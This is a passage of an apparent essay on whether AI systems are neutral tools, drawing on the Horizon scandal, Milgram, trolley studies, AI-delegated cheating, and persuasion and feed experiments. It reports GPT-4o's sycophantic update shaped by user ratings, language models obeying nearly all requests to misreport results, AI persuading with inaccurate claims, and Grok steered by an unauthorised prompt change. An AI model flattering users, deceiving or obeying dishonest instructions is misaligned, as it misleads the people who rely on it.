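Most real systems fall between these extremes. For example, a fault in a chatbot might affect only people who ask about drug doses. Statisticians describe such cases with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when everybody errs together. If n users each have a chance p of error, with the same correlation between every pair, the standard deviation of the number of errors is √(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]). With 1,000 users, a 1% chance of error and a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 32, roughly ten times what it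 would be if the errors were independent.

Whether errors are separate or shared changes what people can learn from experience. An office that finds ten errors a day will keep somebody to look for them, but one that has found none for two months may well move that person to other work. When a shared error then occurs, a clerk who is unsure of a figure and asks a colleague will get the same wrong figure, which will seem to confirm it. A shared error is easier to fix, since one correction fixes all 1,000 calculations, but somebody has to notice it first.

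### The Horizon case

Horizon, the accounting system of the British Post Office, contained no AI. It shows what distance can do even when programmers wrote every rule.

Subpostmasters ran branches under contract to the Post Office, often alongside a shop of their own. *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court ruling on a case that subpostmasters brought against the Post Office, describes how they used the Horizon system. Horizon recorded each counter transaction, such as a stamp sale or a gas bill payment. Every four or five weeks, subpostmasters had to balance their branch's accounts. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold by taking the amounts at the start of the period and applying all the recorded changes. If the branch held less than that, it had a shortfall.

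A shortfall caused by a software fault looks the same on the screen as one caused by theft. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of Fujitsu, which supplied the Horizon system, knew before it reached branches in 1999 that it could show losses that were "illusory rather than real". The version that replaced it in 2010 had faults with the same effect.

People outside the branch could also access its accounts. The two sides agreed to ask Fraser, among other things, whether the Post Office or Fujitsu could access a branch's transaction data remotely, and whether either could insert, edit or delete it. The Post Office could read the data, and Fujitsu could also alter and delete it. A subpostmaster's balance could therefore depend on the work of a stranger in another building.

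Horizon's false figures led to harm through a series of human decisions. The Post Office relied on the system's data to hold subpostmasters contractually liable for apparent losses. It suspended thousands of them, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, and dismissed many. Between 2000 and 2013 it also prosecuted people itself in England and Wales, while public prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought cases on the same kind of evidence. Courts convicted about 1,000 people across the United Kingdom, and another 50 to 60 were charged but not convicted. Some of those convicted went to prison.

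Several of these steps should have worked as checks but instead hid the fault. Subpostmasters who got their branches back after a suspension had usually accepted liability for the shortfall, so their own money made the false accounts balance. Others had reason to plead guilty. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, thinks it very likely that many people were charged with both theft and false accounting. He has little doubt that lawyers advised many of them to admit false accounting, since a theft conviction would probably have meant immediate prison. To anyone at the Post Office keeping count, each repayment or guilty plea would have looked like further evidence that Horizon's figures were right.

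The inquiry also examined harm to people who had not signed the contracts. Neighbours abused some of the people the Post Office had accused, and some families moved away. Relatives attribute 13 suicides to Horizon's false shortfalls, and seven of the people who died were not postmasters themselves. Williams calls it a real possibility that Horizon caused all 13 deaths, but he does not make a finding that it did.

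The most important distance here is a gap in knowledge, but not the kind Jonas described. Subpostmasters began to complain almost as soon as they had Horizon, and the inquiry found that a number of Post Office employees, some senior, knew or should have known that it could produce false figures. The organisation still maintained that the data was always accurate. The subpostmasters had no formal alliance until 2009, and Fraser ruled in their favour in December 2019, twenty years after the first branches received Horizon.

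The rest of the feedback is still arriving. Williams said in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), that he was some months away from finishing the remaining five volumes, which will contain the evidence for his findings about who knew what. Rowe reported for the radio station LBC, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, that detectives had interviewed 12 of the 15 suspects under caution but had not yet sent prosecutors the files for a charging decision. The redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

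Someone who thinks of software as a tool would be largely right to say that Horizon is a story about dishonest institutions, and that a truthful Post Office would have stopped the prosecutions early on. The inquiry blames the Post Office, Fujitsu and people who worked for them, not the program, which supports the claim that people answer for what digital systems do. But the case counts against the claim that a system does what its user makes it do. The users were the people at the counter, and the Post Office argued in court that their carelessness, fault or crime explained the shortfalls, much as one would blame the user when a sound tool produces a bad result.

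### Letters, guns and pollution

People acted at a distance long before they had computers. A letter can ruin someone in another country, a rifle can kill a stranger half a mile away, and smoke from a factory can damage the lungs of people who have never heard of the owner. Waelbers herself mentions a staircase in the castle of Bad Bentheim in Germany. Its builders made the steps uneven to slow attackers in armour, and the staircase still trips tourists centuries later. The objection is that if all of these count as acting at a distance, the point about digital systems is true of many of the things people make.

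The objection holds for each kind of distance taken separately. Chemists developed CFCs in 1928 as a safer gas for refrigerators, and the world used them for more than forty years before Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that the chemicals would destroy the ozone layer. No chatbot has yet had effects nearly as delayed, widespread and unforeseen.

A single error could also affect many people before digital systems existed. John Hamilton Moore's navigation manual, which many ships carried in the 1790s, treated 1800 as a leap year in its table of the sun's position. Every captain who relied on that table would have miscalculated his latitude in the same way. Nathaniel Bowditch, the American who corrected the book, blamed the mistake for the loss of several ships.

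Older technologies also show that people can restore lost feedback. Gunners who fire over a hill cannot see where their shells land, so armies post an observer who can see the impacts and tell the gunners how to correct their aim.

The differences in degree are still large enough to matter. Moore's mistake spread only as fast as books could be printed and shipped, and a captain could throw the book away or compare it with another book or another captain's copy. A company can change a ranking rule for a billion people in an afternoon, at almost no extra cost per person, and can show each of them something different. The nurse cannot see the recruiter's screen or find the others who fell down the list on the same day, so all of them will have trouble showing that they share a problem.

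Something may be new in the case of chatbots. Somebody wrote the letter, and somebody set the type for Moore's table, so at least one person had seen the words before they reached a reader. A chatbot can compose a message to a stranger that no human being has ever read, on a subject that its makers never considered. Automatic calculation has precedents, including Horizon's balances and the credit scores that banks have used for decades. But those systems filled in a number on a form that people had designed. When the output can be almost any text, nobody can go through the possible messages in advance and strike out the dangerous ones. (Makers can also alter a system while people are using it, and AI agents can take steps that nobody requested. Neither of those depends on distance.)

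The effects of a digital system can be easier to trace than those of a factory chimney. A factory owner in 1850 could not have traced his smoke to a particular child. The job-search company probably has a record of every search, so an engineer could list the candidates who lost the most places after the change and ask a few of them how they were getting on. But such records only help if someone looks at them. Horizon kept audit data too, but Fujitsu had a scale of charges for requests to see it, and one of the smaller issues before Fraser was whether those charges had discouraged the Post Office from asking.

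## What distance does to the user's judgment

The engineer who changed the ranking rule did not know about the nurse, but distance may also affect people who know what they are doing to someone else. Moral distance is the weakening of a person's concern or sense of responsibility when the people affected are remote, or when something else carries out the act. A man who would never take £20 from his neighbour's wallet may add £200 to an insurance claim without feeling guilty, although he knows that other customers will pay for it.

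This claim describes how people feel and behave, not what they owe each other. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that a child starving abroad has as strong a claim on our help as a child drowning in a pond in front of us. Someone who disagrees with Singer can still accept that most people find it easier to ignore the child abroad.

In the insurance example, the victims are far away, the man never sees them, and a company's payment system moves the money. Any of these could make the act easy. If the cause is physical remoteness, using a program to harm a colleague at the next desk should trouble someone as much as punching the colleague would. If the cause is not seeing the victim, software makers could help by showing users the people affected. But if people feel less responsible because something else carries out the act, pictures of the victim may not help much.

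### Milgram's shock experiments

The psychologist Stanley Milgram began his obedience experiments at Yale in 1961. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The other man was an actor, and he received no shocks. In four versions, with 40 volunteers in each, Milgram varied how close the victim was and counted how many volunteers went all the way:

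- With the victim in another room, where the volunteer heard nothing from him except pounding on the wall, 26 of the 40 (65%) did so.
- When the volunteer could also hear the victim's protests, 25 (62.5%) did.
- When the victim sat in the same room, 16 (40%) did.
- When the volunteer had to hold the victim's hand down on a metal plate, 12 (30%) did.

Obedience fell by more than half from the first version of Milgram's experiment to the last, which fits the idea of moral distance. But Milgram changed several things at once. Bringing the victim into the room made him both near and visible, so either could explain the drop from 25 obedient men to 16. Hearing the victim made almost no difference. The last version added physical force, but the further drop of four men is small enough to be due to chance.

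In another version of Milgram's experiment, the volunteer only ran the memory test while someone else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. This suggests that having someone else carry out the act makes a big difference, though these volunteers were also agreeing to do something less bad. In a third version, the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. Only about a fifth of the volunteers obeyed fully, and some gave weaker shocks than they reported. Distance from the person giving the orders made these men treat the victim less harshly.

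Later researchers have found serious problems with the studies. The writer Gina Perry went through Milgram's archive and reported in 2012 that the experimenter often departed from his script to keep people going, and that many volunteers had suspected the shocks were fake. In 2020 she and three colleagues analysed a questionnaire that Milgram had never published, and found that volunteers who believed in the shocks were less likely to obey. This matters for the comparison between rooms because a volunteer may find it easier to suspect a trick when the victim is behind a wall. When Perry, Nick Haslam and Steve Loughnan pooled Milgram's results in 2014, they found that volunteers still obeyed less when they were closer to the victim, though pooling the data can't correct flaws in how Milgram collected it.

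### The man on the footbridge

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, separated some of the features that Milgram had mixed together. They used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five railway workmen. A bystander called Joe can save them by sending a sixth workman, who is wearing a heavy backpack, off a footbridge and into the trolley's path, which will kill him. The researchers gave each participant, approached in public places in New York and Boston, one of four versions and asked whether Joe's action was morally acceptable.

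| How Joe does it | Is Joe beside the man? | Does Joe push him? | Average rating | Share approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With his hands | Yes | Yes | 3.89 | 31% |
| With a pole | Yes | Yes | 4.15 | 33% |
| With a trapdoor and a nearby switch | Yes | No | 5.14 | 59% |
| With a trapdoor and a distant switch | No | No | 5.02 | 63% |

The ratings come from Greene's *Solving the Trolley Problem* (2016) and use a nine-point scale where higher means more acceptable. The percentages come from his 2013 book *Moral Tribes*.

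People minded the distant switch about as much as the nearby one. If distance had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between the two ratings would turn up by chance about three times in four (p = 0.74). Touching the man made no clear difference either. The large gap was between the pole and the nearby switch (p = 0.006), although Joe stands next to his victim in both cases. The difference that matters here is what Greene and colleagues call personal force, meaning that the force that hits the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. A second experiment, about throwing a passenger out of an overloaded speedboat, gave the same pattern. People thought that pushing him with an oar was about as bad as pushing him by hand, and that accelerating so that he fell off the back was less bad.

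One objection is that people disapprove of pushing because they doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley. The researchers asked participants how likely the plan was to work. Greene (2010) reports in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* that accounting for their answers shrank the difference between the footbridge dilemma and the usual version with a railway switch by only about 10%. Bence Bago and colleagues also found the effect of personal force in a much larger study across 45 countries, published in 2022.

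Personal force includes pushing someone with a rigid object, so hitting a man with a hammer probably counts, though Greene and colleagues left open whether a sudden blow works like a steady push. Typing an instruction into software does not count, but neither does firing a gun, because an explosion drives the bullet.

Personal force also seems to matter mainly when the harm is deliberate. In another version, Joe runs across the footbridge to reach a switch and accidentally knocks the man off on the way. He uses personal force, yet people judged this about as acceptable as harming the man with a switch. So these results bear more on someone who uses software to defraud a person he could not bring himself to rob. They don't suggest that an engineer who moved the nurse down the list by hand, as a side effect of helping recruiters, would have felt any worse.

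The difference between people's reactions to the pole and the switch does not show which reaction is mistaken. Dale and Gawronski, who are critics of Greene, point out in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* (2022) that Greene himself asks whether people are too sensitive to pushing or not sensitive enough to switches. For someone who builds software, the second possibility is the worrying one, because nearly everything a user does is closer to pressing a switch than to pushing someone.

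Personal force can't be the whole explanation, because people also dislike pointing a fake gun at someone and pulling the trigger. Greene thinks the best explanation is that people learn to feel bad about types of action that have led to harm in the past, and still feel bad when they know no harm will follow. People have learned to feel this way about firing a gun, but probably not about moving a slider on a screen, which most have done thousands of times without seeing anyone get hurt.

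### Drone operators

A military drone operator at a base in Nevada may watch a man in Afghanistan for days before firing a missile at him. Critics feared that killing through a screen would feel like a video game. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh took that worry seriously in *Drones, information technology, and distance* (2013), but argued that the same technology can also reduce moral distance. The cameras show the operator a particular person who eats, visits friends and plays with his children. They also show what is left after the strike, which the crew of a fast jet usually doesn't stay to see.

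In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the health records of US Air Force pilots. After adjusting for differences such as age and earlier deployments, they found that drone pilots were diagnosed with mental health problems about as often as pilots who flew in combat aircraft. This is evidence against the idea that killing from thousands of miles away feels like nothing. But it doesn't show that watching makes operators more careful, since they can be distressed by what they see and still fire, especially under orders. Shift work or long hours could also account for some of the diagnoses.

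Still, the case suggests that what an operator can see matters more than how far away he is. Most software shows its users much less than this operator could see.

### Asking a machine to cheat

The best evidence about AI concerns having something else carry out the act. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people a chance to lie for money. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result, earning one US cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six. Everybody saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

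The researchers assigned 597 people at random to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three instructed a simple program to do it for them:

1. People who reported the rolls themselves were honest about 95% of the time.
2. People who wrote explicit rules had to state which number the program should report for each face of the die. About 75% asked for honest reports.
3. People who trained the program chose one of three sets of example data, in which the reports were always accurate, sometimes too high or always six. About 50% chose the accurate set.
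4. People who gave the program a general goal set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Only about 15% chose full accuracy.

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their levels of honesty were nearly the same.

Köbis and colleagues explain the differences by people's reluctance to see themselves, or be seen, as cheats, which often leads them to turn down dishonest money. Someone who writes rules has to enter a 6 next to a 1, and can hardly miss that this is a lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a respectable-sounding wish. The program then makes up the false numbers, and the person collects the money without having asked for a lie. In a separate check, most people correctly predicted what the program would do after training on each set of example data, so ignorance isn't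 a good explanation, at least for the group that used those sets.

Honesty fell by about 20 percentage points even among people who had to spell out the rules, so vagueness is not the only cause. The researchers had not expected this drop. People may find it easier to order a lie than to tell one themselves, and easier to plan six answers in advance than to look at a 1 and type a 6.

Some of the participants who seemed dishonest may have been confused or careless. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have landed there about 14% of the time, close to the 15% observed. A person who moved the dial a single notch also counted as a partial cheat. The result therefore doesn't show that 85% of people are willing to lie through a machine. But the dial almost certainly did increase cheating, because the main result also held when the researchers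 compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

The results are less alarming when people instruct a machine in ordinary language, as most do with a chatbot. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human assistant and a machine. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) reports that one participant told the assistant to do the right thing, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, much as with the explicit rules. Köbis and colleagues found no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. In a later experiment, where participants reported earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, people asked machines for slightly more cheating.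 On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85.0%.

Human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. The most effective remedy was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that explicitly forbade misreporting the die. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was much less effective with the three newer models. The companies have since released many more models, so these rates are weak evidence about the ones people use now.

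Like a hammer, the obedient models never refused, and in that respect they were good tools. But they can also replace an assistant who might have said no, which a hammer does not. A manager who has a program fill in the tax form instead of a clerk may lose someone who would have objected to a false figure. This would be a loss even if the manager remained just as honest as before.

People also distance themselves from bad acts by having other people carry them out. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission while their managers pressed them to meet sales targets. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, summarised in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), people who could choose somebody to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give the least away.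 The 2022 paper's own experiment is a counterexample. Its participants had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a loss for the whole group, and groups succeeded more often when artificial agents played on their members' behalf. Delegation can therefore also help people keep to a good intention, because people who hand a fixed plan to an agent can't abandon it halfway through, whether from fear or to retaliate against a selfish player.

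### Where the hammer picture fails

"It matters how you use it" suggests that a person already has an intention and uses the tool to carry it out. Köbis and colleagues assigned people to the four groups at random, so the groups should have been about equally honest at the start. The way participants gave instructions changed what they asked for. This is better evidence that an artefact can affect its user's choices than two men's memories of carrying a gun.

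The dial may not have made anyone greedier. Most users probably would have liked the extra 25 cents all along, and the dial let them have it without saying anything embarrassing. The results don't excuse anybody, since a person who sets a dial to maximum profit has still chosen to do so. But the design matters as well as the user's character. A company could reduce cheating without improving anyone's character by replacing a dial with a form that makes people state what they want.

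We can't infer from laboratory tasks how often this happens in ordinary use. The stakes were a few cents, the participants were Americans recruited online, and no colleague or auditor would see the reports. The die-roll task had no obvious victim. A real taxpayer has more to gain from cheating but has to worry about an investigation, and a program may keep a record of exactly what he asked for.

People in these experiments also knew what was at stake. Joe can see that the man will be killed, and everyone who set the dial knew the result of the die roll. The engineer with her chart had no temptation to resist and no victim in mind, and no experiment described here measures how people behave in her position.

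After doing the task themselves and handing it over, 74% of participants told Köbis and colleagues that they would rather do it themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. Employees whose company has already bought the software may not have that option.

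## Systems that stay under their maker's control and change their users

People who call AI a tool usually assume that the user alone controls it and can put it down unchanged. Both are true of a hammer. After selling it, the manufacturer doesn't alter it or learn what the owner is building with it. A carpenter can also leave her hammer in a drawer for a month and be the same person when she takes it out.

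### Control after sale

The legal scholar Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, called a device "tethered" if its vendor can easily change it from afar after the sale. A video recorder that contacts its maker's servers every night can gain or lose functions, whereas an ordinary toaster keeps the functions it was sold with. Zittrain thought that owners of tethered devices had in effect "rented instead of owned" them, even if they had paid the full price at the start.

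Zittrain's main example is a patent case. TiVo, which made digital video recorders, sued the satellite television company EchoStar for infringing its patents, and a Texas jury found for TiVo. In August 2006 the court ordered EchoStar to disable the recorder in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes in customers' homes. EchoStar could have disabled the recorders in those millions of boxes with one software update. When Zittrain wrote, the order was on hold during an appeal and no recorders had been disabled. No court would order a hammer manufacturer to disable the hammers it had sold, because the manufacturer would have no way to do so.

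Some companies have made unwelcome changes for their own reasons, although Zittrain expected them to do so mainly because courts and governments forced them to. In 2016 the home-electronics company Nest shut down the online service behind the Revolv hub, a box that controlled lights and alarms. *Regulation through “bricking”* quotes an owner whose security lights were about to stop reacting to movement. Nest offered refunds, but owners could not choose to keep their hubs working.

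The connection also lets the maker watch what users do. After the 2004 Super Bowl, TiVo could calculate that viewers had replayed one moment, when Janet Jackson's costume came open, three times more often than any other part of the broadcast.

Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski, who study consumer law, acknowledge that tethered products have benefits as well as "pathologies". A customer whose recorder has a security flaw will want the maker to be able to repair it overnight.

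Zittrain also predicted that people frightened by viruses would abandon open personal computers for tethered devices. A critic at the Technology Liberation Front, a technology-policy blog, replied that the two could coexist, and they have. But Zittrain's account of control fits today's chatbots better than the devices he wrote about, because EchoStar customers at least had the box, while most chatbot users only have access to a system that the provider hosts.

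This also removes a defence that Zittrain described. Companies had often tried to restrict users through software, such as songs that would play only three times, but most of these attempts had failed because people cracked the software or refused to buy it. People can still refuse to use a chatbot, and clever wording sometimes gets round its restrictions, but they have no copy of the program to take apart or to keep when the company changes it.

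### The flattering update

OpenAI changed the behaviour of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, twice within a week in the spring of 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it released an update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable. That night it altered the system prompt, the written instructions that a provider places before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

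OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. None of them installed anything to receive the GPT‑4o update, which OpenAI had not announced beforehand because it expected people to find the change subtle.

The cause was how OpenAI trains its models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

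OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh their impressions against the good results. It released the model, and later called that the wrong decision.

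Users' own ratings helped to produce ChatGPT's flattery, so the company did not simply force it on them. A man who asked whether he should leave his job may have pressed thumbs-up for an encouraging answer and regretted it a month later, but the button recorded only what he liked at the time. He also had no way of knowing that his rating would help determine how ChatGPT talked to strangers.

The episode is also a good argument for leaving makers in control. VentureBeat (2025), a technology news site, reported widespread complaints that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI could withdraw the faulty version from all users in about a day, which it could not have done if it had sold them copies on disc.

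Some users had the opposite complaint that August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and people who had grown fond of the older model could not keep it. OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. Unlike a carpenter who prefers an old hammer, these users had to persuade the maker to let them keep using it.

### The change to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as why business software is hard to replace. According to an xAI statement reprinted by VentureBeat, someone had changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it "to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. It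 did not say who was responsible or what the instruction was.

xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). In that incident, Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

xAI promised additional checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and it began publishing Grok's prompts so that anyone could comment on changes. Publication is a real improvement, although a reader of the published file has to trust that it is the one in use.

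The user asked about business software, but someone he had never met chose the subject of the answer. As in the Horizon case, the user was not in control, but the person who made the change and the company that should have prevented it were still responsible.

People noticed this change because the results were absurd. Suppose instead that someone had told Grok to mention a politician's successes slightly more often than his failures. Each user would have seen only their own conversations, all of them sensible, and would have had nothing to compare them with.

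### Whose tool a search engine is

Even when a system works exactly as intended, the intention may belong to someone other than its user. Jon Dron, who studies learning and technology at Athabasca University in Canada, makes this argument about online shops. Dron's *Just a metatool?* defines a tool as an object that a person or other intelligent agent uses to change something else. A sponge is a tool for washing dishes because the person holding it does the washing, whereas a dishwasher is an appliance because the machine does the washing once somebody has loaded it.

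Dron thinks Amazon designed its search box mainly to push products it would like people to buy, which is why shoppers have to scroll through so many that are not quite right. "If it is anyone's tool, it is Amazon's, not ours," he writes. He sees the search terms as the shopper's tools. He contrasts Amazon's search with searching for a file on one's own computer. If the file is there and the search fails to find it, the search is broken, because nobody gains from showing the owner a different file.

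He offers no evidence about Amazon's intentions beyond the experience of shopping there. The US Federal Trade Commission made a similar accusation in a 2023 lawsuit, which Amazon disputes. But the argument doesn't require any bad intentions, as an invented example shows. A shop ranks three kettles by adding up how well each suits the shopper, how much profit the shop makes on it, and how much its manufacturer has paid for a better position:

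| Kettle | Suits the shopper | Shop's profit | Manufacturer's payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 |

The shopper would be best off with kettle A, but the shop puts C at the top and A at the bottom. He might try "quiet kettle" or "steel kettle", but no search term will change how much weight the shop gives to its own profit. Kettle C works, so if he buys it he may never suspect that anything went wrong.

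The shopper is one of several parties using the search at once, so Dron goes too far in saying that it is not the shopper's tool at all. The man wanted a kettle and found one in half a minute. A shop that ignored its customers' wishes would also lose them, which limits how much weight it can give to anything else. But when the parties' purposes conflict, the shop decides whose prevails, and the shopper can't tell from the results how it has decided.

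Social media feeds have the same three parties. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, discussed below, mentions that X sends a user's browser 35 posts at a time, five of them advertisements. The user may want news or amusement, the advertisers want to be seen, and the platform earns more when users stay longer.

### An experiment with X's feed

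*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a feed changes its users' opinions. In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each of them to one feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of those recruited, 4,965 completed the study.

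About a quarter of the participants had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on for this group and off for everyone else.

Switching on the algorithm moved opinions to the right. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone at the median past about 5% of people. The algorithm did not measurably affect which party people supported or how much they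 disliked the other party.

The content of the feeds helps explain the shift. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% against 14.6%) and a much smaller share of posts from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%). People who switched to the algorithmic feed were also more likely to follow conservative activists.

Switching the algorithm off moved the index by only 0.017 standard deviations, in the conservative direction. The uncertainty around that figure is small enough to rule out a return of 0.12 towards the left. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm, so their chronological feeds still included posts from those accounts.

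If that is right, the algorithm still influences people after they stop using it, partly through the accounts they now follow. But nobody in the study had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The two results come from different groups, and the people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were older and better educated, and had changed X's default setting. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. The algorithm may also never have influenced the people who were already used to it.

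The evidence for the effect of switching the algorithm on is stronger, but it also has limits. The effect appeared mostly among Republicans and independents, and the study covered one platform in one summer. For most participants, the only evidence that they kept to the assigned feed was their own report. About 85% said they mostly or always had.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a second experiment, which used a browser extension to reorder posts within X's algorithmic feed. The extension intercepts each batch of posts, picks out the political ones and rearranges them before the user sees them. Gauthier and colleagues report that moving hostile partisan posts up or down affected how people felt about the other party. The extension worked without X's help, so users with the right software have a little more control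 over a feed than the shopper has over the ranking of kettles.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

A feed selects from what other people have written, whereas a chatbot can answer a user's objections, as a canvasser at the door can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI directly with expert humans in four experiments. These involved 6,923 people to be persuaded and 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026.

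In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with either a human or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants did not know which kind of partner they had. The researchers measured the effect as the change in rating minus the change among people who had chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

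| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 human debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had good reason to try hard, since they voted on which proposals to argue for, the researchers paid them to prepare, and the best persuader stood to win £1,000. The 43 who came back for about eight hours of coaching still finished 4.1 points behind the AI, although they had practised against it and seen what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations.

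The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Because this test changed length and speed together, it is unclear which matters more. These limits also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more.

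Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. How many false claims a partner made had almost no relation to how strongly people felt that the partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The usual advice to use a chatbot critically depends on people being able to tell when it is wrong.

In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than those who chatted about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

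Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the first three experiments about the same proposals again, in most cases ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no longer measurably more generous after four and a half months. The claim that users can walk away unchanged is therefore nearly true of a single conversation. But people who use chatbots have many conversations, and the researchers do not know whether the effects accumulate.

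The participants were paid volunteers who dealt with strangers by text and had at most £1 to give away. A friend, or a canvasser at the door, might be more persuasive. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, so the results do not measure how much an ordinary conversation with a chatbot changes people's views.

Because of that last limitation, a defender of the tool framing could say that the researchers were the users, that the AI did what they wanted, and that the participants were the people they used it on. That describes the experiment fairly, but when someone asks a chatbot about immigration, the provider can also be using it on him if it has told the chatbot to favour one policy. The person who changed Grok's prompt clumsily gave an instruction of this general kind. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their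 models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

### AI as an environment

These experiments treat influence as something that happens during use, which researchers can measure by comparing users with non-users. Sacasas, who writes a newsletter on technology and culture, thinks this leaves out the most important effects. He sees AI as an environment that surrounds its users and works on them "from the inside out", however careful they are. People can't pick up and put down an environment as they can a tool, and he suspects that their confidence in their own vigilance makes things worse.

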